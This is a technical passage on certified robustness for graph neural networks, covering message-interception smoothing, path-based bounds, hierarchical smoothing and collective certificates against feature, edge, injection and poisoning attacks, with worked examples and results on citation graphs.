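Let $\Delta$ be the probability that features from at least one attacked node reach $v$. Now imagine smoothing the clean graph $G$ and the attacked graph $G'$ with the same random choices, so that both lose the same edges and have the same nodes ablated. If no message from an attacked node arrives, the network receives identical information about $v$ in both cases and returns the same label. The two votes can therefore differ only on the remaining copies, which make up a share $\Delta$ of the total. For every class $c$,

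$$|p_c(G)-p_c(G')|\le\Delta .$$

In the worst case the winning class loses $\Delta$ and the runner-up gains it. The prediction is safe if

$$p-\Delta>p_B+\Delta ,$$

or, when only the winner's share is known, if $p-\Delta>\tfrac12$. With $p=0.8$ and $p_B=0.1$, the first test tolerates any $\Delta$ below 0.35 and the second any $\Delta$ below 0.3.

The worst-case classifier for this bound predicts $A$ whenever an attacked node's original features reach the target node, and another class whenever the rewritten features do. Message passing allows this classifier, and rules out only classifiers whose prediction changes under attack even when no features from the attacked nodes reach the target.

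### Counting the paths

Take one attacked node $w$ and suppose a single path of $\ell$ edges leads from it to $v$. Its features arrive if the noise spares both the node and every edge on the path, which has probability $(1-p_a)(1-p_d)^{\ell}$. If there are several paths, at least one has to survive. For a network with $k$ layers, the bound is

$$\Delta_w\ \le\ (1-p_a)\Big[1-\prod_{q}\big(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\big)\Big],$$

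where $q$ runs over the simple paths from $w$ to $v$ with at most $k$ edges, and $|q|$ is the number of edges on $q$. A simple path visits no node twice. Longer detours add nothing, because a message can only take a detour if the simple path inside it is open too. Nodes outside the receptive field have no such path, so their $\Delta_w$ is zero.

The product treats the paths as if they broke independently. This is exact for a single source in a two-layer network, because a direct edge and any two-edge paths from $w$ to $v$ share no edges. With three layers, paths can overlap. For example, if two three-edge paths share only their first edge and $p_d=0.31$, at least one survives with probability 0.50, but the formula gives 0.55.

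If one path is broken, the missing edge may also belong to another path, which makes that path more likely to be broken too. Assuming independence can therefore only underestimate how often all the paths break together, and so can only overestimate $\Delta_w$. An overestimate makes the certificate smaller but keeps it valid. Scholten and colleagues prove the direction of the error from the covariances of pairs of path sets. Pairwise covariances don't settle the case of three or more sets, but the inequality holds there too, because edges survive independently and each surviving edge can only help messages get through.

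For several attacked nodes, the same assumption gives

$$\Delta\ \le\ 1-\prod_{i=1}^{\rho}(1-\Delta_i),$$

where $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_\rho$ are the $\rho$ largest values in the receptive field. Picking the largest values covers every choice the attacker could make and avoids a search over all sets of nodes.

Scholten and colleagues use $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$ in one of their main experiments. With these values, a message from a node two edges away on a single path reaches its target with probability $0.69^2\times0.206\approx0.098$. Six such nodes give $\Delta\le0.46$ and seven give 0.51, so the certificate can cover at most six. Adding the probabilities instead gives a cruder bound of 0.59 for six nodes, which would limit the certificate to five. The table repeats the calculation for other positions.

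| Attacked nodes | Chance that one gets through | Most nodes the certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Two edges away, one path each | 0.098 | 6 |
| Direct neighbours, one path each | 0.142 | 4 |
| Two edges away, two paths each | 0.149 | 4 |
| The target itself | 0.206 | 1 |
| Any position, ablation only ($p_d=0$) | 0.206 | 3 |

A node two edges away with two paths is slightly more dangerous than a direct neighbour with one. At this setting, ablation alone covers three nodes in theory but only two in practice. Three nodes give $\Delta=0.4994$, so the winning class would need more than 99.9% of the votes, and the 3,000 samples used in the experiments are too few to establish such a high share.

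All these limits assume an almost unanimous vote. With $p=0.8$ and no information about the runner-up, the certificate covers three second-hop nodes with edge deletion and one without it.

If all the attacked second-hop nodes send their messages through the same neighbour of $v$, the product bound is looser than necessary, because deleting that neighbour's edge to $v$ blocks all of their messages. In the example, the exact calculation would allow eight nodes instead of six. An attacker with a free choice would avoid such a bottleneck, so the product bound is usually only slightly loose. Exact values also take a lot of computation, since the general formula has $2^m$ terms for $m$ paths.

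When the receptive field is a tree, though, its branches are independent and a simple recursion gives the exact value. In a two-layer network, a quarter of the nodes in Cora-ML have tree-shaped receptive fields. Scholten and colleagues found that the exact calculation could enlarge the certified radius, but only slightly. They also deleted edges until every test node had a tree-shaped receptive field, which lowered accuracy from 79% to 77%.

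### Ablation without a graph

The idea of certifying by hiding parts of the input comes from image classification. In the randomized ablation of Levine and Feizi, every noisy copy shows exactly $k$ of an image's $n$ pixels and masks the rest. The probability that at least one of $\rho$ attacked pixels is visible is

$$\Delta^{L}=1-\binom{n-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Applying this to a graph by treating nodes as pixels would give the same $\Delta^L$ even if the graph had no edges, in which case no other node could influence $v$.

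Scholten and colleagues also prove that ablating each node independently gives a smaller bound, $\Delta=1-p_a^{\rho}$, when more than one node is attacked, even with no edge deletion. With ten nodes of which one is visible on average, their certificate can cover six attacked nodes and the older one four. The older certificate leaves exactly one node visible in each copy, so two attacked nodes are never visible together and each additional one adds 10 percentage points to $\Delta$. With independent ablation, some copies show several attacked nodes but count only once toward $\Delta$.

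The comparison is between two different smoothed classifiers, though, and the smaller bound has a drawback. With $p_a=0.9$, independent ablation hides all ten nodes in 35% of the copies, leaving the base classifier with no features. The two schemes are almost the same for large $n$, but receptive fields in graphs are often small, so the difference matters. In the authors' experiments on Cora-ML, the older scheme gave clearly weaker certificates than message interception when applied separately to each receptive field.

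### A ceiling that unanimous votes cannot lift

In Gaussian smoothing, the certified radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1, so only the number of samples limits it. Message interception, by contrast, cannot certify anything once $\Delta$ reaches one half, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

The reason is that Gaussian noise around the clean input can produce any point that noise around the attacked input can, though with a different probability. The votes at $x$ therefore give some information about every input the attacker could cause the classifier to receive. Ablation and edge deletion only remove information, so when rewritten features reach $v$, the base classifier receives a graph that noise on the clean graph could not have produced. Its votes on the clean graph do not limit its prediction on this one.

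For ablation alone, the ceiling follows directly from $1-p_a^{\rho}<\tfrac12$, which requires

$$p_a>0.5^{1/\rho}.$$

No certificate is possible at $p_a\le0.5$. Certifying against an attack on two nodes requires $p_a$ above 0.707, and ten nodes require it above 0.933, which leaves the features of only one node in fifteen visible. Scholten and colleagues confirm on Cora-ML that the share of certified nodes drops to zero once the number of attacked nodes exceeds the limit set by $p_a$.

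Edge deletion raises the limit on what can be certified against attacks on distant nodes, without hiding more features. It can also work alone, with $p_a=0$. An attack on one node two edges away along a single path is then certifiable once $p_d$ exceeds 0.29, and an attack on a direct neighbour once $p_d$ exceeds 0.5, but an attack on the target's own features is never certifiable.

### Results on citation graphs

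The main experiments use the citation graphs Cora-ML, Citeseer (2,110 nodes) and PubMed (19,717 nodes). The four base classifiers each have two layers. They are the standard graph convolutional network, the graph attention networks GAT and GATv2, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and SMA, which replaces the average over neighbours with an aggregate that is less sensitive to outliers.

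Scholten and colleagues keep the test nodes out of the training graph. In the more common set-up, the test nodes are present during training, so a model could learn their labels from a graph network, ignore all neighbours at test time, and appear both accurate and perfectly robust to messages. For each test node, the researchers draw 1,000 copies to find the leading classes and another 3,000 to certify, allowing a 1% chance of error. Their main measure is the share of predictions that the certificate covers, whether or not they are correct.

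The authors tried 1,000 random noise settings for each design and compared the best combinations of accuracy and certified robustness. Attention-based networks did best against attacks on nodes two edges away. The authors suspect that the standard convolutional network does worse because it scales messages by the number of neighbours, which edge deletion keeps changing. Combining both kinds of noise gave the best trade-off on Cora-ML and Citeseer, while edge deletion alone was better on PubMed. These results are the most direct evidence that knowing the paths helps, since ablation alone uses almost no information about the graph beyond the receptive field.

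Heavy ablation also hides the target's own features most of the time, although these are often the best clue to its label. A skip connection restores them by processing the unablated features a second time without any edges and adding the result to each node's final representation. This improved the trade-off, and a smoothed GAT with $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$ reached 79% accuracy on Cora-ML. With the skip connection, the certificate no longer covers attacks on the target itself, so the gain depends on assuming there are none. The authors suggest that a separate smoothing method could protect the target's features.

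Training with less noise than the certificate uses also helped. The GAT with 79% accuracy was trained with an ablation probability of 0.6 and almost no edge deletion. The choice of training noise does not affect the guarantee, which holds for any message-passing network however it was trained.

Scholten and colleagues significantly increased the share of certified nodes in Cora-ML by removing edges before certification. They applied an existing graph sparsification method at test time, which reduced the number of directed edges by 8.5%, from 15,962 to 14,606, while accuracy stayed at 80%. If a second-hop node loses one of its two paths, the chance that its message gets through falls from 0.149 to 0.098, as shown in the table above. Other nodes drop out of the receptive field altogether. A black-box certificate would gain from sparsification only if the votes changed. The guarantee holds only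 if the attacker acts after the sparsification and cannot influence which edges it removes.

The method also runs on much larger graphs, but it loses accuracy. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers in 40 classes, the smoothed classifier with $p_d=0.3$ and $p_a=0.8$ classified only 53% of nodes correctly.

### The comparison with the black-box certificate

Scholten and colleagues report that their certificate is much stronger and faster than that of Bojchevski and coauthors. But the latter was designed for an attacker who changes individual features. To compare the two, Scholten and colleagues divide the number of feature changes certified by the black-box method of Bojchevski and coauthors by the number of features per node. With 2,879 features per node, even dozens of certified changes amount to a tiny fraction of one node, so the black-box method is almost certain to look weaker.

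For the deletion attacks they test, this conversion is too strict. An attacker who can only delete words can delete only those that a paper contains, which may be far fewer than 2,879. Even so, the black-box method would struggle. In the comparison, its noise deletes each word with probability 0.6 and never adds one. After an attack that deletes $r$ words, the knapsack argument then gives a vote share of at least

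$$1-\frac{1-p}{0.6^{\,r}} .$$

For a paper that contains 40 words, certifying against the deletion of all of them requires that fewer than one vote in a billion go to another class. Confirming that with a 1% chance of error would take nearly 7 billion unanimous votes. The advantage against whole-node attacks is therefore real, but it comes mainly from choosing noise that suits the attack, so it does not measure how much knowledge of the graph contributes.

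The difference in speed has a similar explanation. On Cora-ML with $p_a=0.85$, the new certificates stopped improving after 2,000 samples, which took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds to find the paths. The black-box method uses a million samples and takes up to 25 minutes. Scholten and colleagues suspect that their method needs fewer samples because its radius has an upper limit. The formula above supports this. If all votes agree, the black-box method certifies at most 10 deleted words with 2,000 samples and 22 with a million. With message interception at $p_a=0.85$ and no edge deletion, the limit is four nodes however many samples one draws. The speed is useful in practice, but it is partly due to how little a more precise vote could increase the radius.

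For the same reason, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% with 2,000 samples hardly changed the share of certified nodes.

### Exact votes for small receptive fields

Knowing the graph can also remove the sampling error. Scholten and colleagues describe a variant that always keeps the target node and deletes all but $k$ randomly chosen nodes of the receptive field. If the receptive field is small, one can enumerate every possible choice and compute the exact vote share, with no chance of a false certificate.

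Many of these choices are equivalent. In the row of papers A–B–C, if the noise deletes B, C is cut off from A, so whether C is also deleted doesn't affect A's label. The algorithm therefore lists only the connected groups of nodes that contain the target. It runs the base classifier once for each group and multiplies the result by the number of choices that produce that group, which is a binomial coefficient.

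On Cora-ML, when the noise kept a tenth of each receptive field, about half of the nodes received an exact certificate. The authors limited the exact method to nodes with at most 100,000 possible choices, and for these nodes the base classifier had to process only 28% of the choices on average. When the noise kept 3% of the receptive field, the share of exact certificates rose to 72% on Cora-ML, 81% on PubMed and 94% on Citeseer. Larger receptive fields still require sampling. If every node in a graph is connected to every other, each choice leads to a different group, and listing the groups takes longer than trying every choice directly.

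### Noise instead of ablation

Ablation protects against any change to a node's features, which is more than necessary if the attacker can change only some of them. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) considers an attacker who can change the features of at most $r$ nodes, and only by a bounded total amount. The same scheme applies to images, with pixels in place of nodes.

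The noise has two levels. It first selects each node independently with probability $s$, then adds ordinary noise to the features of the selected nodes and leaves the others untouched. This could be Gaussian noise for continuous features or random flips for binary ones. Let $\Delta=1-s^r$ be the probability that the selection misses at least one attacked node. On such copies the original or rewritten features are in plain view, so the worst-case classifier can answer $A$ on all the clean ones and never on the attacked ones. This uses up $\Delta$ of the vote share. The remaining $p-\Delta$ has to come from copies in which every attacked node is noisy, and these make up $1-\Delta$ of the total. Among them the vote share is therefore

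$$p'=\frac{p-\Delta}{1-\Delta}.$$

Any existing certificate for the added noise can now be applied. If it guarantees a vote share of at least $B(p')$ after the attack, then the overall vote share is at least $(1-\Delta)\,B(p')$. For Gaussian noise and a change of length $\epsilon$, $B(p')=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p')-\epsilon/\sigma)$.

Ablation is the special case in which the added noise erases everything, so the attacker's changes no longer matter and $B(p')=p'$. The bound is then $p-\Delta$, as before. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, used in this derivation, shows that this is the exact minimum for a black-box classifier under ablation noise. The ceiling therefore comes from the noise rather than from a loose proof. Hierarchical smoothing has the same ceiling because $s^r$ must exceed one half.

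For equal vote shares and selection probabilities, ablation gives the stronger guarantee because it covers changes of any size. Hierarchical smoothing can outperform ablation only by making the base classifier's task easier, which it can do because noisy nodes, unlike ablated ones, retain some information about their features.

The proof also requires an extra input column that marks the selected nodes. Without it, a selected node whose features did not change would look like an unselected one, and the bound would depend on the details of each attack. A base classifier may ignore the column, but the proof does not use that fact, so the bound is looser than it could be. On Cora-ML, networks trained with the column did better under some attacks, so the column can also give the classifier useful information.

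Scholten and colleagues compared hierarchical smoothing with its two components, random flips and ablation, on Cora-ML. In one test the attacker could delete up to 40 words from a single node. Random flips alone gave higher accuracy but weaker certificates, and ablation alone did the reverse. Hierarchical smoothing combined accuracy and certificate strength better than either component, as it also did on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who changes three pixels by a total length of 0.35. Its advantage was greatest when the attacker controlled few nodes or pixels but could change them strongly. On Cora-ML, they tried 1,000 random noise settings for each method, although hierarchical smoothing has more parameters to cover.

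The ablation baseline on graphs did not delete edges, so these results do not show that hierarchical smoothing beats full message interception. The two methods can be combined. If the noise also deletes edges, an attacked node that the noise leaves untouched matters only when its features reach $v$, and the certifier can replace $1-s^r$ with the smaller $\Delta$ from the path bound. Scholten and colleagues mention this combination but do not test it.

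A calculation suggests that the gain from deleting edges could be large. With Gaussian noise, a vote share of 0.8, $s=0.794$ and an attacker who controls one node two edges away on a single path, $\Delta=0.206$ and the certified length of the change is $0.34\sigma$. Edge deletion with $p_d=0.31$ lowers $\Delta$ to 0.098 and raises this length to $0.63\sigma$. On a real network the gain would be smaller if the missing edges also lowered the vote share.

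### Certificates for other attacks on graphs

Several papers from 2025 deal with attackers who can do more than change features. *AuditVotes* (2025) smooths a graph classifier against edge changes and repairs each noisy copy of the graph before classifying it. On 30 target nodes in Citeseer, an attack that changed four edges per target cut the accuracy of a standard graph convolutional network from 79% to 15%, while the best version of AuditVotes stayed at 83%. Plain smoothing with the same noise also lost no accuracy, but it classified only 17% of the nodes correctly even before the attack. These figures come from running an attack and are not certified, but they show how much a smoothed graph classifier's accuracy can depend on how it processes the noisy copies.

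Other attackers tamper with the training graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides that graph into subgraphs and keeps all the edges of a manipulated node in the same one, so that each manipulated node affects at most one subgraph. Dividing the graph by edges gives weaker protection, because an injected node with many edges could affect many subgraphs. As in message interception, the guarantee comes from limiting how far one node's influence can spread, but here the division of the graph fixes the limit in advance, without random noise.

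Researchers are also still developing white-box methods. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses constraint solving to verify the network itself rather than a smoothed classifier.

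## Receptive fields and many predictions attacked at once

The certificates described so far protect one prediction at a time. A collective certificate bounds how many predictions stay unchanged when an attacker must use the same altered graph against all of them. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2021) uses receptive fields to compute such a bound.

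### Why counting nodes separately is too pessimistic

Certifying each node separately and counting the successes is valid, but it lets the attacker choose a different altered graph for every node.

Suppose three nodes have receptive fields that do not overlap. Each node has a base certificate against one changed feature but not against two, and the attacker may change three features anywhere in the graph. Certifying each node separately guarantees none of the predictions, because the attacker can make two changes in any one receptive field. But an attacker who does so has only one change left, and the other two nodes are certified against one change. At least two of the three predictions therefore survive every attack.

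Computing exactly how many predictions survive the worst attack is usually intractable, so Schuchardt and colleagues instead ask how an attacker would best divide a budget.

### From base certificates to a budget problem

The method first reduces each base certificate to a few numbers. If the attacker can make only one kind of change, such as deleting words from papers, one number is enough. This is $q_n$, the smallest number of changes that the base certificate for node $n$ does not cover. In the example above, $q_n=2$ for all three nodes.

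In the full method, the attacker may add or delete both features and edges. The summary is then a list of the smallest combinations of these four kinds of change that the base certificate fails to cover. For example, the smallest combinations might be two additions, six deletions, and one addition with three deletions. The certificate then covers an attack with one addition and two deletions, because each entry on the list has more additions or more deletions than that. It does not cover one addition and four deletions, because that attack has at least as many of both as the last entry. This summary works for any certificate that covers all smaller budgets whenever it covers a larger one.

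The second step ignores changes that cannot affect a node's label. Given an attacked graph $G'$, we can build a mixed graph that agrees with $G'$ inside the receptive field of node $n$ and with the clean graph everywhere else. Node $n$ gets the same label on the mixed graph as on $G'$, since the two differ only outside its receptive field. If the base certificate covers the changes that remain in the mixed graph, the label is also the same as on the clean graph.

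In the row of papers A–B–C–D from the first section, a changed word in D therefore no longer counts against the label that a two-layer network gives to A. This alone does not strengthen the guarantee for A, because an attacker targeting only A would make every change within A's receptive field. It helps when the attacker has to attack several labels with one budget.

The last step is to find the attacker's best way of spending that budget. Let $b_m$ be the number of changes at node $m$, $\mathcal R(n)$ the receptive field of node $n$, $N$ the number of predictions under attack and $r$ the total budget. The variable $t_n$ is 1 if the base certificate no longer protects node $n$, and 0 otherwise. For one kind of feature change, Schuchardt and colleagues solve

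$$\min_{b,\,t}\ N-\sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in\mathcal R(n)} b_m\ \ge\ q_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r,$$

where every $b_m$ is a whole number and every $t_n$ is 0 or 1. The first constraint lets the attacker count node $n$ as lost only after placing at least $q_n$ changes in its receptive field. In the example, three changes can satisfy it for one node, and the minimum is two.

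The program needs only a summary of each base certificate, so it works with white-box certificates as well as smoothing ones, and could also use message-interception certificates. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) presents a white-box verifier for single nodes and likewise proposes a separate step afterwards to obtain collective guarantees.

The program is tight when the base certificate is the smoothing certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues, meaning that no stronger collective certificate can follow from vote shares and receptive fields alone. To prove this, Schuchardt and colleagues take the attacker's best plan and construct a worst-case base classifier for each node it defeats. Each classifier has the observed vote share, depends only on that node's receptive field, and loses its majority under the plan.

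More knowledge of the model and the attack could tighten the certificate further. The proof allows a different worst-case classifier for each node, whereas a real graph neural network applies the same learned functions everywhere. The program also assumes that a change where two receptive fields overlap hurts both predictions, but an attacker might need to add an edge to flip one label and leave it out to flip another. Schuchardt and colleagues give such conflicts as a reason why separate counts are too pessimistic, but their program only limits the number of changes and doesn't check whether the changes needed for different nodes are compatible.

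### Why a relaxed program still gives a valid bound

Finding the exact minimum is slow because the variables must be whole numbers. On a smoothed graph convolutional network for the Cora citation graph, the time per certificate grew from less than a second to 64 hours as the budget for edge deletions increased, and to 94 hours for feature deletions, though neither budget exceeded about a dozen changes.

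Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let the variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. The attacker may then change half a feature or defeat a third of a prediction. Every attack that was possible before is still allowed, so the minimum cannot rise, and the solution is a lower bound on the number of surviving predictions.

In the example, each change now defeats half a prediction. Three changes defeat one and a half, so the relaxed bound is 1.5 surviving predictions. The true number must be an integer, so we can round the bound up to two again.

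In the tests on Cora, the relaxation lowered the certified share of nodes by at most 4 percentage points for feature deletions and 4.3 for edge deletions. The gap seemed to widen slightly as the budget grew, but nobody has measured it at budgets of several hundred changes, where the method's largest reported gains occur. At those budgets, the true collective certificates may be somewhat better than the reported ones.

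Fractional variables could also weaken the certificate in a less obvious way. Suppose many nodes each withstand three changes but not four, and the attacker can make only three. The separate count certifies all of them, but a relaxed program might treat each one as three-quarters defeated. The formulation by Schuchardt and colleagues avoids this by listing only the failing combinations within the attacker's budget. A node that is safe against the whole budget has an empty list, which fixes its $t_n$ at zero.

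### Limits on what one node can suffer

A total budget alone allows the attacker to rewrite one paper completely or to change one word in each of hundreds. In practice, heavy changes at a single node might be easy to notice, and an attacker may control only a few nodes. The collective program can include extra linear constraints that limit the changes at each node and the number of nodes the attacker controls, without fixing in advance which ones. The attacker needs to control only one end of an edge to alter it.

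These limits strengthen the result even if the base certificate does not account for them. If each receptive field in the example contains only one node whose features the attacker can change, and each node can be changed at most once, the attacker cannot alter any of the three predictions.

On Cora-ML with a budget of 1,000 edge deletions, the certified share was more than twice as large with a limit of one deletion per node as with looser limits. Schuchardt and colleagues also fixed the limit at 16 deletions per node and varied how many nodes the attacker controlled. The certified share stopped falling beyond a certain total budget, because the attacker had already made every change those nodes allowed.

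### Results on five graphs

The main experiments use smoothed two-layer graph convolutional networks and an attacker who deletes features. The votes come from a million noisy copies of the graph. A collective certificate relies on all its base certificates being correct at once, so Schuchardt and colleagues divide the permitted 1% chance of error by the number of nodes. This weakens the certificate only slightly, because confidence bounds widen slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

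The table compares the separate count with the relaxed collective certificate. Reuters and WebKB are graphs built from collections of text documents. The last row uses Zügner and Günnemann's white-box base certificate against added features, with at most 21 additions per node.

| Graph | Nodes | Attack | Average certifiable radius: separate | Collective | Time for the collective program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
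| Citeseer | 2,110 | Feature deletions | 7.18 | 351.73 | 0.29 s |
| WebKB | 877 | Feature deletions | 8.08 | 309.32 | 0.12 s |
| Reuters | 862 | Feature deletions | 6.54 | 265.62 | 0.11 s |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | Feature additions, white-box base certificate | 17.12 | 971.36 | 0.39 s |

The program took 2 seconds on Cora-ML and 336 seconds on PubMed, the largest graph. The separate count gave its highest certified shares on Cora-ML, while the collective certificate gave its highest on PubMed. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this to differences in graph structure, which only the collective certificate takes into account.

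The gains are smaller, but still large, when the attacker can delete both features and edges. On Cora-ML, the separate count certified at least half of the nodes for up to 6 feature deletions, while the collective certificate did so for up to 39. These programs took 107 seconds on average. Against an attacker who both adds and deletes features, the collective certificate certified 30% to 60% of nodes at some budgets where the separate count was zero.

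Better base certificates led to better collective ones. At 21 feature deletions on Cora-ML, the certified share was 88.3% for SMA, the architecture with an outlier-resistant average, and 76.9% for the standard graph convolutional network. RGCN, a variant designed to resist attacks, reached only 74.0%. With this noise and number of samples, the formula for binary data limits every single-node certificate to 20 deletions, even if all the votes agree. Certifying each node separately would therefore give a share of zero at 21 deletions for all three architectures.

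### What the rise from 7 to 351 measures

The best-known result of the paper is that the collective certificate raises the average number of certifiable feature perturbations on Citeseer from 7 to 351. The experiment supports these figures, but the average is an unusual one. With $\omega(r)$ the share of nodes certified when the attacker's total budget is $r$, it is

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)} .$$

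$\bar r$ is an average over budgets, not nodes, with each budget weighted by the share of nodes still certified at it. In the three-node example, every node has a certified radius of 1. Separate certificates cover all three nodes at budgets of 0 and 1 and none from 2 upwards, so $\bar r=0.5$. The collective certificate also covers all three at 0 and 1, then two at 2 and 3 and one at 4 and 5, which gives $\bar r=1.83$.

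The 351 deletions are spread over the whole of Citeseer and amount to about one for every six nodes. The figure therefore does not mean that a typical node withstands 351 deletions in its own neighbourhood, and no node's base certificate covers more than 20. The figure is also an average, so it does not mean that all predictions survive 351 deletions. If the certified share fell in a straight line, two-thirds of the nodes would still be certified at that budget.

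The improvement also depends on the size of the graph. If two disconnected copies of Citeseer were treated as one graph, the separate average would barely change, but the collective average would roughly double because the attacker would have twice as many nodes to attack. The factor of 49 between 7.18 and 351.73 therefore depends on the graph as well as the classifier. It measures how much the separate count underestimates robustness when an attacker with one budget targets an entire graph.

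### When the gain vanishes

If one node lies in all three of the example's receptive fields, two changes at that node defeat all three base certificates. The collective certificate then guarantees zero predictions, the same number as certifying each prediction separately.

More generally, suppose every base certificate fails at $q$ changes and no node lies in more than $s$ receptive fields. Then $r$ changes appear at most $rs$ times across all the receptive fields. Defeating a prediction takes at least $q$ changes in its receptive field, so the attacker can defeat at most $rs/q$ predictions. With 2,000 nodes, $q=10$ and $s=20$, an attacker who makes 350 changes can defeat at most 700 predictions, so at least 1,300 remain certified. With $s=200$, the bound rises to 7,000, which is more than the number of nodes, so no predictions are certified.

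In a dense graph, $s$ is large even with few layers, and more layers increase it quickly. If every node has three neighbours, a two-layer receptive field contains at most 10 nodes, but an eight-layer one can contain 766. Once every receptive field covers the whole graph, the collective program has no advantage over the separate count. Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but all their test graphs are sparse, so their experiments do not show how fast the gain shrinks.

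They also had to restrict one architecture, APPNP, to keep its receptive fields small. APPNP spreads predictions over long distances, so each node's output is a weighted combination of the predictions for many nodes. They kept only the 64 largest weights for each node and set the rest to zero. Certifying such a model without changing it requires a weaker notion of locality, in which distant nodes have only a small influence.

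Edge additions cause a different problem, even in sparse graphs. The attacker can connect any two nodes, which brings each into the other's receptive field. The program must use every node that could influence a prediction in some admissible graph, so for edge additions it must use the entire graph. Schuchardt and colleagues argue that such attacks are inherently harder to certify against and less relevant in practice.

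### Injected nodes

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a collective certificate specifically for attacks that add new nodes and edges to a graph. The attacker can add up to $\rho$ nodes, such as fake accounts in a social network, each with arbitrary features and at most $\tau$ edges, but cannot change the existing nodes or edges. The paper justifies this focus by citing research in which such attacks were easier to carry out and more powerful than changing existing edges.

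Since the attacker can attach a new node anywhere, fixed receptive fields are no longer useful. Lai and colleagues instead limit the probability that a message from an injected node arrives. Their noise deletes each edge with probability $p_e$ and each node, together with its edges, with probability $p_n$. A path of $i$ edges survives with probability $h^i$, where $h=(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. If $n_i$ such paths lead from injected nodes to the target, at least one message arrives with probability at most

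$$1-\prod_{i}\left(1-h^{i}\right)^{n_i}.$$

As in message interception, the prediction is safe if this is less than half the winning class's lead over the runner-up. But the paths are unknown because the attacker decides where the new edges go. Lai and colleagues therefore search for the set of connections that breaks this condition for as many target nodes as possible, and certify the remaining targets.

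Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each path adds a fixed amount. In a two-layer network, some paths run from one injected node through another to the target. Such a path exists only if the attacker creates both edges, so the optimization problem contains products of two unknowns and is NP-hard.

Lai and colleagues relax it to a linear program in two ways. The standard way introduces a new variable for every combination of two injected nodes and a target. Their own version needs only one for each injected node and target, because only the number of an injected node's injected neighbours matters, not their identity. It is also more accurate. On Cora-ML with 140 injected nodes, $p_e=0.7$ and $p_n=0.9$, it certified 56.4% of the targets in about a minute, compared with 17.8% for the standard relaxation.

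The tests use 100 randomly chosen target nodes, all correctly classified before the attack, and average over five such choices. With $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$, the certified shares were:

| Injected nodes | Citeseer, at most 4 edges each: separate | Collective | Cora-ML, at most 6 edges each: separate | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% | 0% | 89.4% |
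| 100 | 0% | 86.2% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% | 0% | 72.6% |

The paper's summary gives the rise from 0% to 81.2% on Citeseer for injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph. But the 140 injected nodes are 6.6% of Citeseer and 5% of the larger Cora-ML.

A rough calculation explains the size of the effect. This noise gives $h=0.02$, so 35 direct edges are enough to break the condition for one target, even if its vote is unanimous. On Citeseer, the 140 injected nodes have 560 edges in total, enough for 16 of the 100 targets. The program gives about 19 lost targets, since the attacker can also use longer paths and not every vote is unanimous. The separate count is zero because the attacker could concentrate on any one target.

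However, the heavy noise also blocks messages from genuine neighbours, which get through no more often than those from injected nodes. The smoothed classifier can therefore make little use of the graph. Lai and colleagues excluded noise settings that made the classifier less accurate than a network that ignores the edges.

The separate certificates do better when few nodes are injected. Lai and colleagues attribute this partly to the relaxation. For up to 12 injected nodes they could also solve the original program, and the relaxed version certified about 5% less.

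On Cora-ML with both deletion probabilities at 0.9, however, most of the shortfall comes from the collective certificate's weaker bound on each node rather than from relaxation. At 100 injected nodes, the separate certificates covered every target, and the collective one covered 90.0%. In this setting, 69 direct edges break the collective condition for any target, and the attacker has 600, so even an exact solution would lose at least 8 of the 100 targets.

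Lai and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of certificate, which needs no extra sampling because both use the same smoothed classifier. One way would be to mark every separately certified node as safe before solving the collective program. The combined certificate would then cover at least as many nodes as certifying them separately.

### One poisoned training set for all predictions

The same reasoning applies to attacks on training data. An attacker who poisons a training set must choose one set of changes before the model makes any predictions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, apply this to bagging, which trains many classifiers on different subsets of the data and lets them vote. An altered training example can influence only the classifiers whose subsets contain it, so the subsets limit an attack's influence as receptive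 fields do in a graph.

Suppose five classifiers vote on the labels of three images, and each correct label wins by three votes to two. Classifiers 1, 2 and 3 are right about the first image, 3, 4 and 5 about the second, and 1, 2 and 4 about the third. An attacker who controls one classifier can flip any of the three predictions by choosing a classifier that was right about that image, so separate certificates cover none of them. But no classifier is right about all three images, so at least one prediction stays correct whichever classifier the attacker controls.

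Chen and colleagues also use an integer program to compute the largest number of predictions that can change together. To save time, they divide the test set into groups, solve the program for each group with the attacker's full budget, and add up the losses. Groups of one give the same result as certifying each prediction separately. Larger groups give a stronger certificate because more predictions must share a single attack, but they take longer to solve.

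*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) computes the exact number of predictions that an attacker can change with the worst choice of flipped training labels, not just a bound on it. The method uses the equivalence between training an infinitely wide neural network and fitting a support vector machine, and writes the support vector machine's training conditions as linear constraints with some whole-number variables. Solving for the worst case under these constraints gives that number. For networks of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

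The collective certificate showed that, for most architectures on all the data sets, worst-case robustness fell with the first flipped labels, then levelled off over a range of intermediate budgets. Earlier attacks had not revealed this pattern. The method requires detailed knowledge of the architecture and its training, and it scales poorly. According to Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, it can handle at most 100 to 200 labelled nodes.

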